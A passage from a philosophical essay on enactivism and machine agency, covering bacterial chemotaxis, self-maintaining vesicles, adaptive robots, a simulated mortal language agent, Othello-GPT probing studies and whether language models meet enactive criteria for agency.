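| Test | *E. coli*, using its chemoreceptors | *Azospirillum brasilense* |
|---|---|---|
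| Offer a chemical that resembles a food but that the cell cannot metabolize | The cell swims towards it | The cell does not swim towards it |
| Stop the cell from metabolizing an attractant | The cell still swims towards the attractant | The cell loses interest in that attractant but not in others |
| Supply another food at the same time | The cell still swims towards the attractant | The cell stops responding to every attractant tested |

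The third test is the most interesting for enactivists because it shows that whether a chemical attracts *Azospirillum* depends on the state of the whole cell. A food that attracts a hungry cell does not attract one that already has another food.

*A PilZ-Containing Chemotaxis Receptor Mediates Oxygen and Wheat Root Sensing* explains that some receptors bind to a chemical, or to a protein that has bound it, while others monitor the chemical's effects on metabolism. Biologists call behaviour that relies on the second kind "energy taxis". According to *Chemotaxis Towards Aromatic Compounds*, one family of energy-taxis receptors senses FAD, a molecule involved in the cell's energy-producing reactions. The review also reports both kinds of chemotaxis in one species, *Comamonas testosteroni*.

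*E. coli* probably uses both as well. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2013) cites evidence that metabolism influences its swimming alongside the receptors Adler studied. In 1997, Igor Zhulin and colleagues reported that glycerol, one of the foods Adler had found inert, does attract it through energy taxis. More oxygen is not always better either. *Bacterial aerotaxis*, a 2026 review, notes that low concentrations attract *E. coli* and high ones repel it, and that bacteria can detect oxygen directly or through its effect on their energy supply.

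An enactivist therefore has a better answer to Adler than saying that his mutants were mistaken. Some bacteria regulate their swimming according to what a chemical does for them. For these bacteria, the claim that they pursue sugar because they feed on it is true even as a causal explanation of their swimming. Experiments have to establish which species do this, and for which chemicals.

Energy taxis, however, relies on an indirect sign of the cell's condition. A receptor that senses FAD would presumably lead a cell towards a nourishing substance laced with a slow poison. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity allows for indirect signs, but *E. coli*'s sugar receptors also rely on one, since the molecules that fit them are usually food. The two mechanisms differ in how closely the sign tracks what the cell needs, so it is hard to say that only one gives the bacterium a norm. Maturana's followers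 could accept every row of the table and still regard energy taxis as another feedback mechanism.

### Self-reproducing micelles and vesicles

A bacterium has so many interacting parts that it is hard to tell which matter for having a goal. Chemists have approached this problem by making compartments that satisfy the definition of autopoiesis and little else. The best known came from Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zurich. Hochkoeppler, Giustini and colleagues (2026) recall in *Pier Luigi Luisi (1938–2025)* that Luisi started out studying how enzymes work.

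In 1992, Pascale Bachmann, Luisi and Jacques Lang reported micelles that reproduce themselves. A micelle is a tiny ball of soap-like molecules, with their water-loving heads on the outside and their oily tails on the inside. The chemists placed an oily liquid, ethyl caprylate, on top of alkaline water. Where the two met, the oil slowly split, and one of the products was a soap, caprylate. The soap built up very slowly until there was enough for its molecules to gather into micelles. These took up oil and brought it into much closer contact with the water, so soap production suddenly accelerated and more micelles formed.

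The micelles' boundary helps to produce the molecules it is made of, which is the loop that Maturana and Varela described. But there is hardly any network inside the boundary, and nothing in the 1992 system wears out and needs replacing, so the reaction runs until the oil is gone.

Hansjürg Zepik, Elisabeth Blöchliger and Luisi added decay in 2001. They used vesicles, which differ from micelles in having a double layer of molecules around a drop of water, much like a cell membrane. Their vesicles consisted of oleate, another soap. One reaction made new oleate from a precursor, while a second reaction destroyed it by oxidation. If *p* is the rate of production and *d* the rate of destruction, the amount of oleate *m* changes as

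dm/dt = p − d.

The chemists could alter the conditions to make *p* greater than *d*, so that the vesicle population grew, or less than *d*, so that it shrank. When the two rates were about equal, the total amount stayed roughly constant while the molecules were replaced. The paper's title calls this a chemical model of homeostasis.

This is a real physical system that lasts only while it replaces what it loses, so it avoids the objections to a cell that exists only in a computer's memory. The vesicles' need for oleate follows from how they work, so nobody had to declare it vital. Still, the chemists supplied the oxidant that destroys oleate, and without it the vesicles would have needed replacement material much more slowly. When destruction outpaces production, no part of the system speeds up production or moves towards more precursor, so the vesicles are not adaptive by Di Paolo's standard.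 The chemists, rather than the vesicles, found the balance that looks like self-regulation.

Bourgine and Stewart reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, described in *The embodied transcendental*. The model resembles the 1974 program, except that the membrane's components act as the catalyst, turning a substance from outside into material that repairs holes in the membrane. Bourgine and Stewart called the model autopoietic but found nothing in it that qualified as sensing or acting.

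Michel Bitbol and Luisi agreed in 2004 that such compartments are not cognitive. They compared a micro-organism with a vesicle that takes up a precursor for its own reproduction. A micro-organism's metabolism selects what it exchanges with its surroundings and can change in response to unfamiliar molecules, whereas the vesicle just absorbs its one precursor. Bitbol and Luisi inferred that the simplest autopoiesis can occur without even the simplest cognition, and that autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient for life. Froese and Ziemke (2009) explain in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that Bitbol and Luisi nevertheless rejected Bourgine and Stewart's complete separation of autopoiesis and cognition. They thought that minimal cognition requires a system both to produce itself and to interact dynamically with its surroundings, which excludes Bourgine and Stewart's robot.

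The vesicles' behavior alone doesn't settle which position is right, because both sides agree on what that behavior is. But it does make Maturana's original claim that living is cognition hard to defend, unless one accepts that a vesicle supplied with precursor is cognitive.

### Synthetic cells

Researchers have since filled vesicles with much more of a cell's machinery. In 2004, Vincent Noireaux and Albert Libchaber enclosed an extract of *E. coli* in vesicles with DNA for a pore-forming protein. The extract read the DNA and made the protein, which settled in the membrane and let in small nutrients. With these pores, the vesicles could make protein for up to four days. The contents thus changed the boundary in a way that kept them supplied. But the ribosomes and enzymes that made the protein came from bacteria, and the vesicle could not replace them.

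Barbora Lavickova, Nadanai Laohakunakorn and Sebastian Maerkl addressed this missing part in "A partially self-regenerating synthetic cell" (2020). Their system made some of the proteins it needed to make proteins, and it stayed active for over a day. It ran in tiny chambers that the researchers had manufactured and supplied with fresh material, so it did not make its own membrane. Each of these two experiments achieved only part of what autopoiesis requires.

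Others have started with a living cell and simplified it. In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute published a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes. It grows and divides, so it is autopoietic if any bacterium is. People chose its genes, but it still has to make its own enzymes and membrane to stay alive, and its needs depend on how it works. If self-maintenance gives ordinary bacteria goals of their own, then this bacterium has them too, and having a designer does not by itself make a system's goals derived.

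Luisa Damiano and Pasquale Stano, a former colleague of Luisi's, proposed in "A Wetware Embodied AI?" (2021) that synthetic cells might serve as a new kind of body for artificial intelligence, organized on autopoietic lines. The idea is attractive because a chemical system could be artificial and still have something to lose. It is still a research programme, and the synthetic cells chemists have assembled from separate components are far from maintaining themselves unaided.

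Xenobots, small clusters of living frog skin and heart cells that move about in a dish, suggest a quicker route. Veloz argues that their movement and coordination arise from the same processes that hold the clusters together, not from a program imposed from outside. The individual cells certainly maintain themselves, but it is less clear that moving benefits the cluster. The first xenobots lived on yolk stored in their cells, so they did not have to move to get food. If movement does not affect how long a xenobot lasts, it does not serve a need.

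### Robots that keep their neurons within limits

Unlike vesicles, most robots sense and act very well, but nothing they do keeps their parts in existence. In an experiment published in 2000, Di Paolo tried to make robots slightly more like organisms by giving a simulated robot an internal condition to protect. Froese and Ziemke describe the experiment in some detail.

The robot had two light sensors and a network of artificial neurons that controlled its movement. It was supposed to approach a light, and then another light appeared somewhere else. Di Paolo used artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful controllers. He selected robots for approaching lights and for keeping each neuron's firing rate between an upper and a lower limit. If a neuron's firing rate went outside these limits, its incoming connections started to change according to a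 rule that had evolved with the robot.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, much as psychologists have had people wear goggles that distort their vision. At first the robots turned away from the light. In some of them, this pushed the neurons' firing rates out of bounds, and the connections changed until the rates were back within the limits. By then those robots were approaching lights again. The same robots could recover from other disruptions they had never encountered.

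The rule for changing connections is an example of Ashby's second-order feedback. Di Paolo's robot adapted to reversed sensors without any part of it having to detect the reversal, which supports the idea that a system can adapt to an unfamiliar problem without representing what has gone wrong.

The experimenter, however, set the limits on the neurons' firing. A neuron that fires too fast does not burn out, and the robot would last just as long if every neuron stayed outside those limits. Froese and Ziemke also point out that the connection between stable neurons and approaching the light is largely arbitrary. In some evolved robots, the neurons might stabilize while the robot was fleeing from the light. In a bacterium, by contrast, failing to find food eventually damages the machinery it uses to search for food.

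Flexible behaviour does not even require a variable of this kind. Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey evolved a simulated robot to look for food that could lie towards either the warm or the cold end of its environment. The robot learned which end to search, and it switched ends when the food moved, although the connections in its neural network were fixed. Its slowest neuron seemed to track which kind of environment the robot was in.

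*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) distinguishes whether an artificial agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from the agent itself. Di Paolo's robot does something like evaluating its behaviour, since an internal change in effect signals that something is wrong, but the criterion does not come from the robot itself.

### Two principles for an enactive machine

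Froese and Ziemke turned this difference into two design principles. A system should be able to generate its own identity at some level of description, and it should actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. Roughly, the first principle requires a precarious system that produces itself, and the second requires adaptivity. Froese and Ziemke consider both necessary for sense-making but do not claim that together they are enough for intentional agency.

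Froese and Ziemke deliberately do not specify where the limit in the second principle comes from. Di Paolo's robots satisfy a weak version of the principle, in which somebody imposes the limit, and Froese and Ziemke think the robots are useful for studying how adaptive regulation works. The strong version requires a limit that follows from the system's own identity.

To show why the difference matters, they consider a robot that Bourgine and Stewart imagined, which counts as cognitive as long as it keeps moving around a table without falling off. If the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table, it stops being cognitive by Bourgine and Stewart's definition as soon as it crosses the middle, although nothing has changed for the robot. This argument is convincing for the added rule but less clear for the edge of the table, because a fall might smash the robot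 whatever anybody had decided. Physical damage can therefore make a limit partly independent of the experimenter, even in a machine that doesn't produce itself.

Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. They think it rules out designing an agent directly and also rules out the usual kind of artificial evolution, which needs individuals that somebody has already specified. Engineers would instead have to design surroundings in which an agent forms by itself. This seems stricter than their theory requires. Designers had a large part in making the bacterium with 473 genes, but it still produces itself. On the enactive view, what matters is how a system keeps going now, so building one directly would do no harm if it worked.

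EcoBot-II comes nearer to having a metabolism than most robots. Chris Melhuish and colleagues designed it to run on unrefined organic matter, which microbes inside its fuel cells convert into electricity. Froese and Ziemke imagine that it could also gather enough of this matter for itself. The microbes and the robot's foraging would then depend on each other, in a loop broadly like that of a metabolism. But the robot would not be making its own motors, wheels or casing, and Froese and Ziemke agree with Melhuish and colleagues that the combination is a symbiosis between a robot and some microbes. Only the microbes clearly have a metabolism, and they already had it before they were put in the robot.

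### Vulnerable bodies

In "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft bodies and sensors throughout the material, so that a robot could detect strains and injuries to itself and organize its behaviour around avoiding them. This would improve on artificial neurons in one respect, because a tear in such a body would be real damage. But engineers would still have to decide which bodily states the robot tries to preserve, and sensing a tear would not by itself enable the robot to rebuild itself.

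In 2022, Man and Damasio, with Hartmut Neven, tested a related idea in software. They trained neural networks to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, and let the things a network classified affect its learning rate. Recognizing them correctly helped a network keep its ability to learn within a good range. When the researchers kept changing which labels went with which images, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

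Here a mistake can impair the process that made it, which is closer to the bacterium's situation than losing points would be. But a handwritten seven affects the network's learning rate only because the researchers chose to link the two. The experiment is good evidence that vulnerability can be useful to a learning system, but it does not show that anything matters to the network.

### An agent that talks to stay alive

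*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) is the most explicit attempt so far to engineer mortality. It takes three conditions from enactive work on language: a speaker should have a body, take part in exchanges that change both sides, and be precarious. The simulated agent's body is a single number, its health, which starts at 350 and never goes up. Each encounter with a partner includes four steps of ageing. Each step lowers health by about one unit when the agent is healthy and by almost two when it is close to death.

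The partner sends a written request in a polite or businesslike tone, and the agent chooses one of four replies. It can refuse silently, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal for protection, or answer and propose protection as a fair return. If the partner agrees to protect it, ageing does no damage in that encounter. At full health, the replies use up 0, 0.25, 1.75 and 1.75 units respectively.

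For a healthy agent, staying silent therefore costs about 4 units. If *q* is the chance that the partner agrees, refusing with an appeal costs on average

0.25 + 4(1 − q),

which is better than silence whenever *q* is above about 6%. Answering costs 1.75 + 4(1 − q), so it is better than silence only if *q* is above about 44%. The agent has to learn these chances. It estimates them from what happened after similarly worded requests, and from its history with the particular partner. It does not have to learn how its health changes, because Chen and Chen built that in, along with the aim of preserving as much expected life as possible.

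Chen and Chen raised the agents in two simulated worlds with opposite rules about which kind of answer suited which tone, and each group learned its own world's rule quite well. Agents that used what they knew about tones and partners then survived about one and a half encounters longer than versions that lumped all their experience together, a gain of between 5 and 6%. Health affected the agents' choices only slightly. Moving an agent from good health to near death changed its choices by about 5 percentage points more than the same move did for a version whose planning ignored its current health. One reason may be that poor health raises every penalty in the same proportion, so the reply with the smallest penalty often stays the same.

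To isolate the contribution of mortality, Chen and Chen continued the life of each of 400 experienced agents under three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, each encounter damaged the agent, but it regained its health before the next. In the third, its health never changed. Agents in the second and third conditions pursued an external score for winning protection. In all three conditions, the agents kept what they had learned about language, and a reply that suited the request raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. Only the mortal agents started the next encounter healthier after a suitable reply.

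That last result was almost inevitable, since restoring an agent's health removes any difference in health by definition. The agents without lasting damage still used language just as skilfully, which is more informative. At least in this simple world, agents did not need to be mortal to learn how to get a partner's help.

The agent's stakes come entirely from a variable its designers declared vital. When health reaches zero, a rule ends the simulation, but nothing the agent uses to learn or reply has worn out. We could rename health "money" and death "bankruptcy" without changing any equation or result. Chen and Chen acknowledge that the body is simulated, and that self-production and norms generated by a system's own organization would be stronger than what they built. They use "linguistic agency" to mean a measurable arrangement of causes. By that measure, they find that six earlier systems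 already have it, including language-model agents in a simulation that shuts them down permanently when their power runs out. Someone who agrees with Jonas about metabolism will probably think the measure is too easy to satisfy.

Chen and Chen next want to connect the agent to a physical body in which some damage is irreversible. The loss would then be real, as it would be for Man and Damasio's soft robots. But brake pads also wear out irreversibly, and a car that learned to signal its driver to brake gently would still need a mechanic to replace them.

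## Separating a machine's own distinctions from its observer's

Chen and Chen's agent would behave the same if they had called its health "money", because only the number affects it. Descriptions of machines often use words like this, whose meanings have no effect on the machine, and the distinction between an organism's niche and an observer's environment offers a way to find them. Maturana applies the term "niche" only to living systems, but every entity has a domain of interactions, so we can ask what can affect any given machine and which events that people tell apart have the same effect on it.

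### Words that belong to the designer

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores brought Maturana's ideas to computer scientists in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). They argued that a program can work only with the objects, properties and relations its programmer has specified, so it inherits the programmer's blind spots. For example, a program that plans deliveries from a list of roads and distances cannot allow for a flooded road unless someone gives it a way to record floods.

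Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) explain in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* that only the designer of such a program connects its symbols with objects in the world. She connects the chairs in a room with her own concept of a chair, and that concept with a symbol in the program. In the 1980s, roboticists such as Rodney Brooks tried to supply the missing connection between program and world with sensors and motors. Brooks took from Uexküll the idea that each kind of robot would have its own perceptual world. A person's description of a chair as something to sit on, for example, probably means nothing to a robot on wheels.

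Sensors give a robot its own contact with its surroundings, but people can still describe its behaviour in terms that apply only to themselves. The computer scientist William Clancey called this the frame-of-reference problem. An observer who sees both the robot and its surroundings may mistake her description of its behaviour for an account of what happens inside it.

Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, uses the imaginary vehicles of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg to illustrate how easily observers attribute their own distinctions to a machine. The simplest vehicle has one heat sensor and one motor, which runs faster when the sensor is warmer. Someone watching it swim around a pond would say it was restless and disliked warm water. Another vehicle has a sensor and a motor on each side. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away from a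 heat source and seems to fear it, although its mechanism is only two wires connecting the sensors to the motors. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the source and hits it.

An observer may also attribute the complexity of a creature's surroundings to the creature itself. Emmeche describes an ant dragging a pine needle around one obstacle after another. Its route is complicated mainly because the forest floor is, so a biologist who drew the route would learn more about the ground than about the ant.

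In a 1998 experiment that Ziemke and Sharkey describe, Phil Husbands and his colleagues used artificial evolution to produce controllers for a real robot with a camera. The robot had to approach a white paper triangle on a wall and avoid rectangles. The successful controllers often used only two pixels of the camera's image. A robot with such a controller could not have distinguished a triangle from any other shape that had the same effect on those pixels as the robot moved, even though an observer would naturally say that it recognized triangles.

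### Whether a robot has an Umwelt

Ziemke and Sharkey imagine a wheeled robot in a room with boxes on the floor and pictures on the walls. Its infrared sensors respond to solid objects at short range. The boxes and the walls make it turn, so both count as obstacles, while the pictures never affect it.

A robot's classes can also change with its internal state. Tom Ziemke trained a robot to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. The robot could detect the boundary line as it crossed, but afterwards it could not sense which side it was on. It solved the problem by changing its internal state, so that it approached an object in one state and retreated from the same object in another. An observer who listed only what the robot's sensors could detect would have missed the difference between inside and outside.

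Uexküll thought that machines follow human rules, which only humans can change. Ziemke and Sharkey argue that this no longer describes robots that learn, because nobody writes the rules these robots end up with, and often nobody can interpret them. But they do not conclude that such robots have purposes. One of their examples is a robot that moves towards the calling song of a male cricket, much as a female cricket does. The female may mate with the singer, but nobody thinks the robot wants to mate, and its arrival counts as a success only by the experimenters' standards.

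The cricket robot shows that a machine's standard of success can come entirely from outside the machine, but not that its way of sorting sounds exists only in an observer's description. If two songs affect the robot's circuits differently, they do so whether or not anyone is observing.

Emmeche asks for more than this, because he takes an Umwelt to be the world *as an animal experiences it*. He sets out an argument that robots have one:

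1. An Umwelt requires only a suitable loop between sensing and acting.
2. Even simple robots have such a loop.
3. Robots therefore have an Umwelt, and being one feels like something.

People who reject the conclusion usually reject the first premise, saying that a loop supports an experienced world only if it belongs to a living creature that is already an active subject. Emmeche notes the obvious reply that this assumes what it should prove, by attributing a hidden capacity to organisms and denying it to machines. He still sides with those who doubt that robots have an Umwelt, and concludes that artificial systems are only partly "situated" because they do not experience one in the full sense.

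An enactivist can answer the charge of hidden capacities by pointing out that biologists can observe whether a system maintains itself by replacing its parts. This doesn't explain why replacing its parts would give a system experiences, and examining a robot's sensors won't explain it either. Emmeche says that our knowledge of a bat's sonar gives us only a model of the bat's Umwelt within our own, and the same would be true of our knowledge of a robot's sensors. Engineers can more easily establish what a robot can distinguish, and they can do so without deciding whether it experiences anything.

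### Four machines compared

The comparison below treats each machine as a device that controls its behaviour, and so ignores kicks and spilled coffee.

| Machine | What an observer says it deals with | What can affect its behaviour | Who or what fixed that range | Bearing on its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature of the room | The temperature of its own sensor | The manufacturer chose the sensor, and the householder chooses the setting | None in normal use |
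| Robot vacuum cleaner | Rooms, furniture, stairs and dirt | Pressure on its bumper, reflected infrared light, the turning of its wheels and the voltage of its battery | The manufacturer chose the sensors, though the robot may build its own map | A flat battery stops it and a fall may break it |
| Reinforcement-learning agent playing a video game | Enemies, doors and treasure | The values of pixels and, during training, a number called the reward | Designers chose the inputs and the reward, and training determined which differences change its actions | None, since losing the game leaves the program intact |
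| Language model that handles text | People, questions and whatever the text is about | Sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words | Designers chose the tokens and the training text, and training determined which differences change its output | None directly, since its operators keep the computers running |

If someone holds a candle under a thermostat in a freezing room, the heating goes off because the thermostat responds only to the temperature of its sensor. It is the householder who describes this as a mistake about the room. Unlike an autopoietic system, the thermostat regulates a temperature that plays no part in maintaining the thermostat itself.

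Many robot vacuum cleaners detect stairs by shining infrared light at the floor and measuring how much comes back. A black rug may reflect so little that the robot won't cross it. The owner can tell the rug from a staircase, but the robot treats both as one kind of thing to back away from. This class has some connection with the robot's survival, since avoiding things in it prevents falls, but the manufacturer chose the class for that purpose.

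Low battery voltage is the signal in the table most likely to bear on the machine's own continuation. Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises" between 1948 and 1950 that used a similar signal. A bright light normally repelled them, but when their batteries ran low, the bright light in their hutch attracted them and they went in to recharge. The light's effect on a tortoise thus depended on whether it needed power to keep moving. This is more like hunger than anything in a thermostat, although the tortoise's parts would have survived a flat battery.

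The reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. Rafiee and Sutton compare it with a control system, which measures its current distance from a target. The agent can assess a whole course of action by its effects, including much later ones. But somebody else defines the reward. If a programmer reversed the reward's sign before training, the agent would learn to avoid treasure as readily as it would otherwise have learned to collect it.

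In the last two rows, designers fixed the possible inputs but did not specify how the system would sort them. A language model might treat two sentences as equivalent that its designers would distinguish, or distinguish two that they consider equivalent. Choosing the inputs does not make the sorting the designers' own. People don't choose their eyes either, and a bacterium inherits the genes for its receptors. Enactivists consider it important that the bacterium builds those receptors itself, but that concerns how it maintains itself, not whether its receptors sort chemicals.

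The table also depends on what the observer counts as the system. If she counts only the language model's network of numerical connections, tokens can affect it but power cuts are not among its inputs, whereas a power cut does affect the system if she includes the computer that runs the network. Maturana's theory does not remove this choice for machines whose parts do not produce one another. Once she has specified the system, however, she can still be wrong about what it distinguishes.

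### Looking for a network's own categories

Board games are good for testing such claims because researchers know the state of the board after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, of the kind used for language models, on Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

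The network received only lists of moves, each written as one of 60 tokens, such as A4, and learned to continue a list with a legal move. Nobody gave it the rules, a board or the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It did almost as well on games it had never seen, so memorizing games cannot explain its success.

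Li and colleagues used *probes* to test whether the network represented the board. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict a fact from the activity inside a network, here whether a given square is black, white or empty. A *linear* probe can only multiply the activity of each unit by a fixed weight and add up the results. A nonlinear probe can combine the activities in more complicated ways. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, so the network seemed to represent the board only in a complicated form.

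In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description by replacing black and white with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe could then identify the state of nearly every square.

| Categories | Kind of probe | Best accuracy in Li and colleagues | Best accuracy in Nanda and colleagues |
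|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | Not tested | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same result for "mine" and "yours", with accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

A little algebra shows how the two sets of categories can give such different results. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc belongs to the player whose turn it is when

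m = ct

equals 1. Suppose the network's activity contains m and t as separate quantities. A linear probe can read off m directly. To find the colour it would need a sum am + bt + k that is positive when m and t are equal and negative when they differ. But adding the sums for the two cases in which m and t are equal gives 2k, and so does adding the sums for the two cases in which they differ. Since 2k cannot be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can find the colour because it can, in effect, multiply m by t.

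A legal move in Othello always traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour the player has, so a network that classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" needs only one rule for both colours. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives much the same explanation, pointing out that the network has to produce both players' moves.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the categories affected its predictions. In 1,000 positions, they altered the network's activity as if one disc belonged to the other player, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The network therefore uses the distinction between "mine" and "yours" when it predicts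 moves.

These researchers were not writing about niches, and their results serve here only to illustrate Maturana's theory. They illustrate it well because people see black and white discs on an Othello board, and researchers tried those categories first. Nanda and colleagues draw a similar lesson, warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

A nonlinear probe recovers the colours black and white very well, and alterations based on such a probe change the network's predictions almost as effectively as those based on "mine" and "yours". We therefore shouldn't infer that the network cannot tell black from white. "Mine" and "yours" are easier to extract by one particular method, which researchers chose. Nanda and colleagues raise this difficulty with the example of a unit that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. One could call it a nonlinear representation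 of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and the latter might be more natural for calculating gravity.

Even the board may be partly an observer's category. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the current player's discs. Altering the network's record of the board still changes its predictions at this stage, so the network does use the board, though it may use other information too.

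Saying that the network knows which discs are "mine" corrects one description borrowed from the observer but introduces another. The network does not play for either side, and its training rewarded legal moves, not winning ones. "Belonging to whoever moves next" describes the category better.

The original network is tiny by current standards. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained language models on different amounts of data from Li and colleagues' two collections of games, using methods meant to avoid weaknesses in the earlier work. Models trained on many games predicted the next move well. This supports the claim that such models can learn the game from move lists, but it does not by itself show which categories a model uses. Identifying those categories is harder with ordinary text, because there is no complete list of facts to check a probe against and researchers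 can easily miss a distinction they did not think to look for.

### Whether a distinction has to matter

Probes and alterations can show whether a category makes a difference inside a machine or exists only in an observer's description, but they cannot show that the category matters *to* the machine. If the Othello network misclassifies a "yours" disc as "mine" after training is over, it predicts an illegal move, but the network itself does not change. Maturana requires a cognitive system to act in ways relevant to maintaining itself, and the network's categories do not meet that requirement.

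Functionalists would question why a machine's distinctions must help it survive to count as its own. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it is alive. If a state responds to the right differences, combines with other states and guides the system's behavior, then on their view it already does everything a distinction has to do. The survival requirement looks arbitrary to them, chosen because organisms happen to satisfy it.

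Human examples give this reply a good deal of support. A retired piano tuner can hear that two strings are slightly out of tune with each other, and the distinction is hers even though she no longer needs it to make a living. Enactivists can say that it belongs to a network of habits, or to the life of a creature for whom other things matter. That may be true, but they would then be conceding that a particular distinction can be someone's own without serving her survival, and they would have to explain what being alive adds to the distinction itself.

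Ziemke and Sharkey object that functionalists treat the workings of a nervous system as independent of the body it controls. Ziemke and Sharkey are right that similar behaviour does not establish similar inner workings, as the robot with two pixels shows. But Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal state and observed the result, rather than relying on behaviour alone, so this objection does not undermine their claim that the network uses the distinction.

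Enactivists have a better case about error. A causal role determines what a system does in each situation, but not which of its actions are failures. An illegal move is a failure by the rules of Othello and by the researchers' training objective. If the researchers adopted a variant of the game in which that move was legal, the same prediction would become correct without any change in the network, much as Dennett's soft-drink machine began to detect balboas after it was moved to Panama. Functionalists can therefore more easily defend the claim that the network draws its own distinctions than the claim that it has its own standard for getting them right.

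## Language models and AI agents judged by the enactive conditions

Whose standards a machine follows is a more pressing question for language models than for the small Othello network, because they describe aims, correct their work and, once connected to other software, carry out long tasks. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and his co-authors required an agent to be an individual, to follow its own norms and to be an active source of its interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They updated the paper for publication in 2025, when companies had begun to sell models as "agents".

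Barandiaran and Almendros admit that a language model would count as an agent under a theory that defines thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. Under that theory, a model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella does what a person does. The model cannot see the rain, but neither can someone who reads the forecast indoors. They object that this makes the term "agent" too liberal, because a system can produce an output without performing an action. Their verdict therefore relies on the enactive argument that a system gets its norms from maintaining itself.

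### Three verdicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, such a model is not an individual, because nothing it does produces or maintains it. People build the computers, run the training and pay for the power. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text, the network that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the program is doing.

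They add that a model's own activity does not directly affect it. That is true after training, but their own account of training methods includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the ratings change the model's connections. Rafiee and Sutton think this kind of learning resembles enactive ideas in some ways, though they find key elements missing or weak. Reinforcement learning still does not make the model an individual in the enactive sense, because engineers choose the scoring and decide when to stop, and a model that scores badly changes without falling apart.

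Normativity fails for a related reason. In the first stage of training, the network's connections change so as to reduce the error

L = −ln p,

where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives "chess" a probability of 0.01 after "Elephants don't play", the error is about 4.6. At a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1. Engineers defined this error, and a large one never endangers the network. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the standard is wholly external to the model, which is not precarious and has nothing to lose by doing badly.

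They also point to behaviour. Models can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when asked, but "never 'realize' their mistake" otherwise. This is weaker support, because enactivists think bacteria have norms, yet Adler's mutant bacteria swam towards galactose they could not use and showed no sign of noticing their mistake. And even a model that caught all its mistakes would have nothing at stake.

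Barandiaran and Almendros partly concede interactional asymmetry to language models. A bare model does nothing until it is prompted and then, in their image, rolls down a fixed slope to the next token. But each token it adds changes the input for the next one, and if engineers also give the model stored notes, plans and access to other programs, it can partly reshape the slope. They still think an action must come from an individual that follows its own norms, so no model, however active, will be an agent by their standard until it meets the other two conditions.

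*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore 2025) also denies that current systems are agents, partly because they work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". That description fits a thermostat better than a language model, because users can give a language model new tasks in ordinary language. Barandiaran and Almendros have the better argument, since a system's goals can be flexible and still come from outside the system.

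### An automaton that converses

Barandiaran and Almendros don't want to dismiss language models as mere statistics, so they also describe them as automata, systems that carry out long series of operations without help but do not define their own identity or norms. In their terms, translating a letter is an action when a human translator does it and an operation when a model does it, even if the two translations are identical.

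Barandiaran and Almendros call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton", which keeps up its side of a conversation. They also call it a "library-that-talks" because it is an intermediary between its users and the enormous body of text from which it learned. People wrote those texts for purposes, so the recipes and apologies a model produces have the structure of purposeful writing. Further training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore describe models as "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded", but not purposeful. They think users experience a real conversation partly because the users complete it themselves, as they might imagine an absent friend's replies.

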